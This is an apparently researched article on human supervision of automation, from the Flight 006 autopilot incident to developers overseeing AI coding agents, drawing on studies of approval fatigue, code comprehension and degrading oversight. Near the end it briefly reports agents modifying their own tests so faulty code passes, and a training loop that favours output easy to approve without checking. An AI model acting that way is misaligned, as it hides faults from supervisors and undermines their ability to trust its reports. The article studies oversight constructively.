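The NTSB believed that the captain would probably have noticed the growing imbalance if he had disconnected the autopilot when the engine trouble began, as his training recommended. He would have had to make each correction himself to keep the wings level. The tracking experiments by Young and by Kessel and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, support this view. But flying by hand would also have demanded attention when he was already struggling to watch more than one instrument.

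The captain could have learned the same thing from a smaller intervention. Boeing's training manual told pilots who lost an engine while flying on autopilot to adjust the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centered before disconnecting the autopilot. Pilots who follow this instruction must look at the wheel, and using the rudder also removes most of the imbalance. The flight recorder showed that the captain used no rudder before he lost control.

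He could also have worked out the problem without touching anything. He knew that an engine on the right had failed and that the wings were still level, and the NTSB thought that a pilot with his experience should have known that the autopilot couldn't use the rudder. The autopilot must therefore have been holding the wheel to the left. Asking what was keeping the aircraft level would have given him a reason to check. This was a failure of comprehension, which he could have prevented by processing the displays he already had more actively.

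But relying on a busy pilot to ask that question is risky. Norman describes another flight, on which fuel was leaking from one wing and the autopilot had turned the control wheel to compensate. Nobody noticed the wheel until the flight engineer reported an odd fuel reading and the captain started looking for other signs. When Norman took part in an informal re-creation in a simulator, the flight engineer missed the wheel even though he had read the report of the original flight. This was only one trial, but it suggests that operators can miss a cue they know about if nothing draws their attention to it.

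Norman argues that the trouble with automation is poor feedback rather than too much automation. If a first officer had been flying Flight 006 by hand, he would probably have remarked that he had to keep increasing his correction. An autopilot could give a similar warning. If it had alerted the crew when the wheel passed 15 degrees, the alert would have come before 10:13:10, according to the flight recorder. That was at least half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit and a minute and a half before the captain disconnected it. Only this kind of feedback could have helped a captain whose attention was elsewhere and who had no reason to suspect the wheel.

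Norman acknowledged that such a warning is easy to design for a known problem, but said that in 1989 nobody knew how to make an autopilot comment sensibly on problems its designers had not foreseen. Human partners can also fail to comment. He cited a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

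The attitude indicator already showed the bank during the last 52 seconds, so more information would not have helped the captain much. He needed something to interrupt him, such as an alarm or a colleague. The first officer told him that the aircraft was banking right, but only at about the time the captain disconnected the autopilot. The captain had not asked the first officer to fly or to help with the engine, and could have asked him to watch the aircraft's attitude.

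The aircraft would have had to descend even if the crew had been more engaged or had better feedback. At its weight, its long-range cruising altitude on three engines was 37,000 feet, 4,000 feet lower than it was flying. *A 1985 B747 Incident*, a commentary hosted by Bielefeld University, describes flying so high as the crew's major misjudgment. Still, the same engine had lost thrust at 41,000 feet or higher on two flights in the previous four days, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude without losing control. The engine failed on those flights as the crews reduced power to idle, so the thrust imbalance may have been smaller, but they had the same autopilot and displays.

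## Ways to keep a supervisor thinking without returning full control

The captain of Flight 006 needed something to make him look at the control wheel and ask why it was turned. Designers and trainers can prompt supervisors to think this way without returning full control. They can give supervisors part of the work for a while, train them to look for trouble before an alarm, have them predict or approve what the machine will do, show them the reasons for its actions, or measure their attention and intervene when it drops. But a method can keep supervisors watching the display without doing much to improve their understanding.

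*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) sorts the recommendations from influential research on automation into six areas. It is meant for carmakers but also draws on other fields.

| Area | What a carmaker might do | Share of studies that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Skip automation that needs constant oversight | Under about 5% |
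| Reduce the role objectively | Limit how long or where the automation runs | About 50% |
| Reduce the role subjectively | Change how much of the driving people feel is theirs | Under about 20% |
| Shape behavior | Train, reward or select attentive drivers | About 50% |
| Support thinking | Design for drivers' mental processes and their ideas of how the system works | About 70% or more |
| Use the surroundings | Draw on information about the road and the task | About 70% or more |

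These shares measure how often researchers recommend an approach, not how well it works. The last two areas are so broad that almost any display improvement would fit one of them. Few studies suggest avoiding the role, but a survey of ways to keep supervisors engaged was unlikely to include many that did.

### Returning the task for a while

Adaptive automation changes the division of work between person and machine during the job. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, list three possible triggers: an event in the task, a drop in the person's performance, or a signal from the brain or body.

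In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested whether a short spell of manual work would improve later monitoring. Over three half-hour sessions, people tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while a computer controlled the engines. For the first 40 minutes, everyone was bad at catching automation failures. Halfway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly did. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout. After the computer resumed the engine task, both groups with a manual spell caught more failures.

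The period of manual control could have helped by giving people practice at reading the engine gauges, by breaking up the monotony, or by reminding them that engines go wrong, which would make them less complacent. Kessel and Wickens's students monitored better after three days of steering, which is evidence that practice helps. But Parasuraman and his colleagues counted only detected failures, so we can learn little from their results about how well people understood the system.

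The success of a fixed schedule is encouraging because a designer can return the task to everyone at a set time without finding out who has stopped paying attention. The main drawback is that people lose the automation's help while still doing their other work. Suppose an operator performs a task 10 percent worse than the computer and takes it over for ten minutes in every ninety. Average performance falls by only about 1 percent, but if those ten minutes coincide with an emergency, the extra work may be more than the operator can handle. Quiet periods are the safest time to return a task, and supervisors are also most likely to be bored then.

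### Training people to get ahead of the alarm

Idaszak and Hulin (1989), in *Active Participation in Highly Automated Systems*, varied participants' goals without changing the system. They had 112 male students work in pairs on a simulated industrial process. Each student watched a diagram of about a dozen components whose values drifted, and could adjust any that went wrong. Simple rules linked the components. For example, if two components fed a third, both their values had to stay below the third's. A component reached a warning limit shortly before it went out of range and set off an alarm.

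Idaszak and Hulin told half the students to use the rules to find and correct problems before an alarm appeared. They told the other half that the computer would apply the rules and raise an alarm when necessary, so they didn't have to watch the screen all the time. A nature film played during the task for anyone who got bored.

| Average | Told to prevent alarms | Told to respond to alarms |
|---|---|---|
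| Time to notice a component at its limit | 6.7 s | 8.8 s |
| Time to notice an alarm | 3.1 s | 4.8 s |
| Score on questions about the film (out of 42) | 11.9 | 24.6 |

The students who tried to prevent alarms noticed problems sooner. The other students averaged 8.8 seconds per warning limit, out of a maximum of ten, which suggests that they missed many limits altogether.

There is much less evidence that the active students understood the process better. When Idaszak and Hulin asked everyone to draw their part of the system from memory, the active students knew roughly one more component value than the others, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Later, some components stopped responding to adjustments, and the students had to work out which one had caused the failure. Among pairs allowed to discuss the problem, active students gave the most plausible answers and passive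 students the least plausible, but this result was also borderline (p = 0.08). Idaszak and Hulin conclude that active participation improves both monitoring and diagnosis, though their evidence for monitoring is far stronger.

Even the monitoring result may be due more to attention than to depth of processing. The passive students were allowed to look away and, judging by their scores on the film, many did. Idaszak and Hulin could have separated the two explanations by telling all the students to watch constantly and teaching only half of them to use the rules.

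Active students found monitoring harder and more effortful. But when the system failed, passive students felt a much larger increase in difficulty. This kind of training seems to move some of the effort from the emergency to the quiet period before it. Students can sustain that effort for an hour, but operators on a night shift would have to sustain it for eight hours and do so again the next day.

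Operators may be more willing to keep thinking about a process if doing so achieves something on an ordinary day. Idaszak and Hulin describe a biscuit factory, studied by Buchanan and Boddy, in which new equipment gave the workers who ran the ovens rapid feedback on production. The workers used it to adjust the temperature and improve the biscuits, instead of just watching. Production improved, and they found the job more interesting. This is one case, without a comparison group, and adjusting a process that is already running well can also make it worse. But trying to make better biscuits gives a worker a reason to think about the oven every few minutes, even if it doesn't break down all year.

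### Deciding before the machine answers

The active students in Idaszak and Hulin's study had to judge that something was going wrong before the computer alerted them. A designer can have the operator judge first in any task where the machine gives an answer. In the three-road problem, the driver would choose a road, or predict which one the expert system will choose, before seeing its choice.

Like choosing by hand, predicting the system's choice should strengthen comprehension because the driver has to compare the roads. A driver who sees the system's choice first can find it reasonable and move on, but one who has already predicted "freeway" and then sees "highway" has to explain the disagreement. Research on the generation effect also suggests that people will remember a conclusion they produced themselves. However, the evidence from supervisory work is indirect, since Idaszak and Hulin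 encouraged students to anticipate problems but never required a prediction. The generation effect experiments used words, so they provide little evidence about how people understand a process.

How much a prediction task makes a supervisor think depends on what they have to predict. Suppose the operator of a reactor must predict where the coolant valve will be in five minutes. An operator who has watched it open steadily can extend the trend and answer correctly without wondering why it is opening. A better question is what the temperature would do if the valve stayed where it is. To answer that it would rise, the operator has to realize that the reaction is giving off more heat and that the computer is compensating.

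Predictions can also become a habit. If an expert system nearly always recommends the two-lane highway, a driver can predict "highway" every time and nearly always be right without looking at the gas figures. A question directs attention to whatever its designer had in mind, so asking about coolant every ten minutes could leave an operator less likely to notice a failing pump.

If a machine makes 60 decisions an hour and a supervisor needs 20 seconds to make a considered prediction of each, predicting all of them takes 20 minutes of every hour, which may cancel the benefit of automating the task. Predicting a random one in ten takes two minutes. Supervisors who don't know which decisions they will be asked to predict might keep up with the others too, just as expecting questions may have kept Kaber and Endsley's students attentive when the computer was doing everything. Neither approach suits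 decisions that the machine must make within seconds.

### Showing people what the machine is doing

A transparent system displays what it is doing, why, and what it expects to do next. The reactor's display might read, "Valve at 90 percent because the reaction is giving off more heat. Cooling reaches its limit in about six minutes." This gives the operator a conclusion she would otherwise have to work out from the valve's history.

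That may be all the help she needs, but the display can't make her think about what it shows. She may not look at it, or she may read it as routinely as the thermometer, without considering what to do when the cooling runs out. If a faulty sensor makes the explanation wrong, an operator who has not compared the readings herself is unlikely to notice. Transparency also makes comprehension harder to measure, because she can answer a question about heat by repeating what she just read.

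Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experimental studies of transparency in safety-critical work. The benefits differed with what people had to do:

| The person's job | Studies | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the machine's proposals | 6 | Three studies found better decisions and one found no effect; workload did not change |
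| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Mostly better performance, with awareness the same or better and workload often lower |
| Only monitor | 6 | No clear effect |

We would expect this pattern if information helps mainly when people have a use for it, because people who have to accept or reject a proposal need to know the reasons for it, while people who only monitor can ignore them. However, the monitoring studies hardly measured performance, so they had little chance of finding a benefit. Only one of the proposal studies measured situation awareness, and it found a gain on SAGAT but none on the self-rating scale SART. In the others, better information may have improved decisions even if people didn't think harder about it. In one study, pilots who were supposed to catch bad plans checked the machine's plans less when it was more transparent. This saves time if the plans are good, but it could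 let bad ones through.

Where the information appears also matters. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three of the reviewed experiments with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing next to the equipment it was controlling, and some operators also heard spoken messages. The operators found the work less complex, responded faster and detected more problems in the plant. In the third, a single automated system started up the whole plant, and extra displays showed its activities separately from the plant. These displays did not improve awareness or workload, and operators detected fewer problems. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to watch the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The operators presumably still understood what the automation was doing.

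Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency increased workload, and one of these inferred the increase from longer looks at the display, which might equally mean that people were taking in more. But 12 of the studies used students or other people without expertise in the job, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. An expert who can already tell what a system is doing may gain less from an explanation and still have to read it.

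### Asking before control changes hands

The most direct challenge to transparency comes from a US Army experiment. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 Army aviators do four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: respond to warning lights, retune a radio, keep a circle on a target, and manage fuel. A computer model estimated each aviator's workload from what was happening in the tasks. The system automated a task when the estimate rose too high and gave one back when it fell too low.

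Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed color to suggest a handoff, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the system made the handoff and the aviator couldn't reverse it. The transparent display added a panel that showed the workload estimate and the thresholds for switching, and let the aviator adjust some of the system's rules. The opaque display had only the switches. The simulator froze at intervals for SAGAT questions.

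| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Workload, rated during the task (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task (0–100) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |

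Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload and the opaque one improved comprehension and projection. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs for demanding flights.

The averages support only part of this. Comprehension was higher with the opaque display, though only barely when handoffs were voluntary. But projection was much higher with the transparent display. Pilots' own workload ratings did not differ reliably between displays. The claim about workload is based on a combination of ten measures. Only two of them, multitasking and the response to warning lights, differed reliably on their own, and the averages for both were better with the transparent display. Mislabeled columns can't explain all of this, because swapping the labels would correct the projection result but reverse the comprehension result. Until someone resolves these contradictions,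 the experiment is a poor reason to hide information from pilots.

Voluntary handoffs had a more consistent benefit, raising comprehension by 0.15 with the opaque display and 0.25 with the transparent one. The aviators also did better on the radio task and did not rate their workload reliably higher, so the extra decisions seem to have added little burden. However, their perception scores fell.

The aviators' comprehension may have been quite narrow. As an example of a comprehension question, Vogl and colleagues describe one about which tasks had been automated during the previous round. Someone who approved each change has an advantage on that question, much as Slamecka and Graf's students remembered the words they had produced. Knowing which tasks are automated is valuable, since airline pilots often miss changes in the autopilot's mode. But an aviator could know that the computer had taken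 over the fuel task without knowing that a tank was running low. The aviators could also ignore suggestions, and if they ignored many, they had fewer changes to remember.

The Army experiment's and the review's findings on transparency can both be true because they concern different information. Many of the reviewed displays showed the reasons for a plan or its likely consequences. The Army panel showed why the system was switching tasks on and off, which did not help an aviator tune a radio or balance fuel. It was also a separate display to look at, like those in Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment.

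### Detecting a supervisor who has stopped thinking

All of these methods interrupt or burden supervisors who are already thinking hard. A system that could detect when a supervisor had disengaged could use them only then.

Carmakers have used simple versions of this. Of the seven that Cabrall and colleagues examined around 2017, most judged attention from the driver's handling of the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane, and only Cadillac used a camera pointed at the driver. Tesla's system first displayed a message to hold the wheel. If the driver did nothing, it began beeping about 15 seconds later, announced after 30 seconds that automatic steering was unavailable for the rest of the drive, and slowed the car. These checks can detect that a driver has let go of the wheel or looked away, but not whether a driver who is watching the road is also thinking about it.

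Di Flumeri and colleagues measured brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Fourteen professional air traffic controllers supervised simulated traffic at Munich airport for 45 minutes with full automation, and for another 45 minutes with a system that checked their vigilance every five minutes. When vigilance was low, the system returned some of the work to them, highlighted aircraft they hadn't looked at, and displayed questions about the traffic.

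With this system, the EEG classified the controllers as having low vigilance 39 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent under constant automation. The controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner. Their workload ratings rose from 38 to 43 out of 100, but with so few controllers this could have been chance. Di Flumeri and colleagues did not test whether the controllers understood the traffic better, and could not measure their performance because full automation left nothing to score.

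The EEG result is also somewhat circular. To train the system to recognize each controller's vigilance, Di Flumeri and colleagues recorded a 15-minute session and treated the first five minutes as vigilant and the last five as not. During the first five minutes, they also asked two questions about the traffic, so the system may have learned to recognize the brain activity involved in answering questions. If so, giving controllers work and more questions would raise the score whether or not they understood more. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they also needed a comparison in which the automation changed at random times. A fixed schedule worked in the 1996 experiment, which gives some reason to think that much of the benefit would remain with random timing.

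Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to detect awareness itself. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley.) Thirty-one people worked on a flight simulation much like the Army's while six kinds of sensor recorded their brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. The simulation froze twelve times for 18 yes-or-no questions, six at each level of situation awareness. Smith and colleagues then tested how well the signals predicted the scores on trials they had held back, using

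Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average score)

A perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All signals in one equation | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Separate prediction from each sensor, then combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye tracking only, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

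In the single equation, the signals did not help predict comprehension, the level that automation most often seems to damage. Combining separate predictions worked better but still left most of the variation unexplained. Smith and colleagues caution that the single-equation models may not yet be useful for intervening during real work.

Even these figures may be too favorable. To reduce noise, Smith and colleagues averaged each score with those from the trials just before and after it. A trial they held back for testing therefore shared some of its answers with trials they had used to build the model. Each person also contributed to both sets, so the results don't show how well the model would work on someone new. Each averaged score also covers about six minutes, including two after the trial itself, and an operator can lose track of an aircraft much faster than that.

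Even with a reliable signal of the operator's awareness, a designer would still have to decide whether the system should return tasks or take them over. Smith and colleagues suggest that a system could return tasks gradually as awareness falls, but might have to take them over if awareness becomes critically low. A bored operator, who needs more to do, and an overloaded one, who needs less, may both score badly on the same questions.

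Whether the interruptions are worthwhile depends on the false alarms. If, to use invented numbers, a supervisor is disengaged at 10 of every 100 checks, a detector that catches 80 percent of these lapses but also goes off at 20 percent of the other 90 checks will interrupt 8 lapses and 18 moments when the supervisor was engaged. Interrupting at 26 random checks would catch only two or three lapses. The detector is worth wearing electrodes for if catching about five more lapses matters enough and interrupting an attentive supervisor does little harm. Asking what the reactor would do without the computer's help might be worth the interruption, since the question could be useful even to someone who was paying attention, but suddenly handing over the coolant valve probably would not be.

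## People who supervise AI assistants and agents

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands, to add refunds to a billing program. The agent proposes a plan, asks permission to run some commands, changes several files and reports that the tests pass. Each time, she accepts or rejects another controller's actions, like Kaber and Endsley's passive information processor. She can do this with or without much thought. She might work out what a refund should do to a customer's balance before approving the plan, then look for that rule in the code, or she might see that the tests passed and move on.

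An agent's state is harder to follow than a reactor's. A reactor operator finds the temperature in the same place every day and knows what value is normal. An agent has no fixed display of its state, so the programmer has to piece it together from the plan, the agent's written reasoning, the commands and the changed files. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe this material as dense, fast-moving and spread across components that can change or disappear. The programmer also can't check refund code against one right value, because there are many correct ways to write it, and there is often more of it than she can read. But she usually has more time than the captain of Flight 006, who had a few minutes. She can spend an afternoon testing the code before any customer uses it.

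Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, separate two meanings of being "in the loop". In an information loop, people receive information but usually aren't expected to act. In a control loop, they also send instructions back to the machine. Wilson and colleagues argue that most AI decision systems have no way for people to send instructions back, so the phrase "human in the loop" overstates what the reviewer can do.

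A programmer supervising a coding agent is in the control loop because she can stop the agent or give it new instructions. But she can be in the control loop without being in the information loop, or the reverse. If she approves a command without knowing which files it will delete, she has control but lacks the information to use it. A summary that reports the deletion afterward gives her the information too late to prevent it. Wilson and colleagues interpret Endsley and Kiris's 1995 paper as mainly about the information loop. That interpretation fits the experiment, which measured awareness, but Endsley and Kiris reduced awareness by taking away control.

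### How developers oversee agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits and instructions in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent work; most had broken the work into small tasks that it finished quickly.

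Planning could take a lot of thought. Developers questioned the agent's design, and one wrote the crucial lines when the agent repeatedly failed to produce what was needed. They were actively processing information about the program, though they would write little of it themselves. But several then treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. If the agent departs from the plan, they may have a good understanding of the planned program but not of the one the agent wrote.

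The developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's summaries, and trusted the agent most in areas they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers as "cognitively distant" from code they had not written. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Another read and approved every line because colleagues would need to know exactly how the code worked. Like other supervisors, developers seem to think harder when they have a use for the result, though interviews can't show how much any of them understood.

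People who supervise agents may not be able to read everything the agents write. The operator in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) could not realistically review all the code, and delegated both writing and reviewing to agents. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a survey of 21 experienced users, of whom 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code, but 11 preferred to check in only at key milestones.

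### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve an agent's steps one by one may stop considering the requests, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions went ahead on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval does harm.

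Even an alert user can't understand a request if the prompt contains too little information. This problem differs from fatigue, where users could understand the request but don't try to. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial tools are a raw command on a single line. Better information might therefore help users more than greater effort on their part.

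Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. This approval fatigue differs from complacency because someone can behave this way while distrusting the agent.

One remedy is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites a report by Anthropic that this cut permission prompts in its coding agent by 84 percent. In a hypothetical session with 200 prompts, spending 20 seconds on each would take 67 minutes. With 84 percent fewer prompts, it would take 11 minutes. That makes careful review feasible, but people may not use the time for it.

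### Understanding code that an AI wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested 54 computer science students on how well they understood their own programs. Each student built a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe, without knowing that a test would follow. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

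The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They did worse at recognizing which elements and pieces of code were in their program and at explaining what a piece of code was for. Their loss therefore included simple recall, unlike in the 1995 navigation experiment. They were not clearly worse on questions about how the page would behave if a piece of code changed, which demanded the most reasoning about cause and effect and come closest to testing projection.

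Balepur and colleagues then had all the students add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. After a statistical adjustment for the quality of that code, they did worse. But this adjustment compares them with students who had reached the same quality largely by themselves and may have been more capable in ways the background quiz did not measure.

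In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people each write one short program alone, write another with help from a language model, and read only the description of a third. Oertel and colleagues then planted errors in all three programs and asked each person to find them.

| Average | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with the model | Had never seen the code |
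|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Found errors that people put down to memory | 59% | 34% | Not applicable |

People who worked with the model understood the code less well than people who wrote it themselves, but much better than people who had never seen it. They also spent about ten minutes less on programming, and their later search took only half a minute longer. The errors they missed were a bigger drawback than the extra search time.

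Much of the advantage of writing code alone came from memory. Each program had four errors, for a total of 140 in the code people had written alone and 140 in the code they had written with the model. They found 124 in the code they had written alone and recognized roughly 73 of those from memory. In the code written with the model, they found 112 and recognized roughly 38. This resembles the generation effect. People don't need to reason about an error they notice because the line looks unfamiliar, so the experiment can't show whether they also reasoned better about their own code.

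*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar loss of memory. Immediately after the session, 85 percent of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 percent of those who had used it.

In all three experiments, people who used AI also spent less time on the work. Some of their loss may come from spending less time with the code rather than from thinking about it more passively. An experimenter could test this by asking the AI group to spend the time it saved studying the code.

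### Errors that the tests do not reveal

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's work. Thirty-six people used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error but passed the required checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions.

In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the example provided would not. To think of the refund test, a person has to consider what the program is supposed to do.

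Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 tasks. Their checks fell short in different ways in the other 43:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required one | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| A test of a relevant risk, but not the faulty part | 5 |
| A result that exposed the error, which the person did not recognize | 5 |
| The person recognized the error but did not fix it | 4 |

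Most people were active, but usually not in a way that could expose the error. When they did produce evidence that exposed it, they recognized the error in 30 of 35 tasks. Air traffic controllers who only monitored traffic may have had a similar problem when they had to find conflicts unprompted.

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed the error. They were better at judging how thoroughly they had checked. The sixteen people who caught one error and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the error. They may have been judging their effort correctly without knowing whether it was enough.

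A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task containing the error came immediately after one that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people had the second order, and some errors were much harder to find than others, so the drop should be tested with more people.

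Nobody in this experiment wrote the programs by hand, so it can't show that using an agent made people worse at finding errors. Programming skill clearly mattered, with beginners fixing 17 percent of the hidden errors and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Failing to learn a skill and losing track of the current state

A programmer who knows a language thoroughly may still not know that an agent changed the error handling this morning. A clear summary might correct that in minutes. A beginner who has read every change may know what the agent did but not that it will make the program freeze. He needs training, which a better display won't quickly replace.

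In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a programming library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could answer questions and write the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, though the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not reliably faster. It fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them.

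Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Relied on it more and more | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
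| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The last group is the most interesting for supervision, because its members learned how the code worked even though the AI wrote it. But the group had only two members, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better or more motivated learners. To test whether the method caused the difference, researchers would have to assign some people to ask for explanations and others to delegate.

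Other studies suggest that the effect on learning depends on how people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with the gains concentrated among those who had used it to explain concepts. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. This may be because weaker solvers asked more often. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests.

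None of these learning studies asked people about the current state of a system they were supervising, but learning and understanding a system's state are related. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who already knew more about web programming understood their own programs better, even when an agent had written the code.

### Which findings from aviation carry over

Some findings from aviation and process control now have direct tests with AI tools, while others are still analogies:

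| Earlier finding or theory | Evidence from AI assistants and agents |
|---|---|
| People understand less when a machine does the task | Balepur and colleagues and Oertel and colleagues found a loss, though memory and time may explain part of it |
| Comprehension suffers while perception survives | Balepur and colleagues found losses in simple recall too |
| People do worse when they have to continue without the machine | Balepur and colleagues found no overall loss, only one after adjusting for the quality of the starting code |
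| People don't notice that they have lost awareness | Dissanayake and colleagues found high confidence after missed errors, but Balepur and colleagues' students did sense that they understood less |
| People check less when automation has been reliable | Dissanayake and colleagues have suggestive evidence from a few people |
| Practice at the task improves later monitoring | Analogy: skilled programmers catch more errors, but these experiments did not assign practice |
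| Detection declines over a long watch | Analogy: these experiments did not test long, uneventful monitoring |

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* notes that agents may modify their own tests. An agent that changed a test so that faulty code passed would hide the fault from a supervisor relying on that test, much as the autopilot on Flight 006 hid a failure by keeping the wings level.

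The existing tests used short tasks and relatively weak models. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, and Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1. The agents available in late 2026 are far more capable. Better agents make fewer mistakes but produce more work between reviews, so the effects could be larger or smaller with them.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people become less able to oversee agents the more they do it. Reliable oversight requires critical judgment, awareness of the situation and skill at the underlying task. They argue that long use of automation weakens all three, and that current agents make this worse by needing frequent approvals and producing more than anyone can follow.

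They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on people's approval, and a tired supervisor approves a confident, simple summary more readily than one that raises difficulties. If developers count that approval as success, training will favor output that is easy to approve without checking carefully, which weakens oversight further.

Mitchell and colleagues apply older research on automation to agents when they write that operators become "passive information processors". They cite Bainbridge's account of operators losing skill, research on declining skills and vigilance with sustained AI use, and the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues recorded. They also cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. This evidence makes the claim plausible, but much of it, including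 the essay experiment, concerns people using AI rather than overseeing agents.

Researchers would have to follow the same supervisors over months to show that oversight itself causes the damage. In the short term, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved instead, fixing 28 percent of the hidden errors in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. They may have improved because they learned what they had missed, which supervisors at work often don't find out.

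Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy, some for the developers of agents and some for the organizations that use them:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Supervisors record their own judgment before seeing the agent's |
| Better-designed decisions | The agent presents a complete unit of work for review, not every step |
| Monitoring of oversight | The organization plants known errors and counts how many the supervisor catches |
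| Training | Supervisors regularly do the task without AI |
| Scheduling | Supervisors take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | People who benefit from an approval don't give it |

Mitchell and colleagues did not test these measures as a package. Planted errors look especially useful because they measure whether people detect problems and can give reviewers feedback they otherwise lack. Review times and approval rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret, since a quick approval may come from an expert who understood the change at once. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start adjusting their work to score well on the measures.

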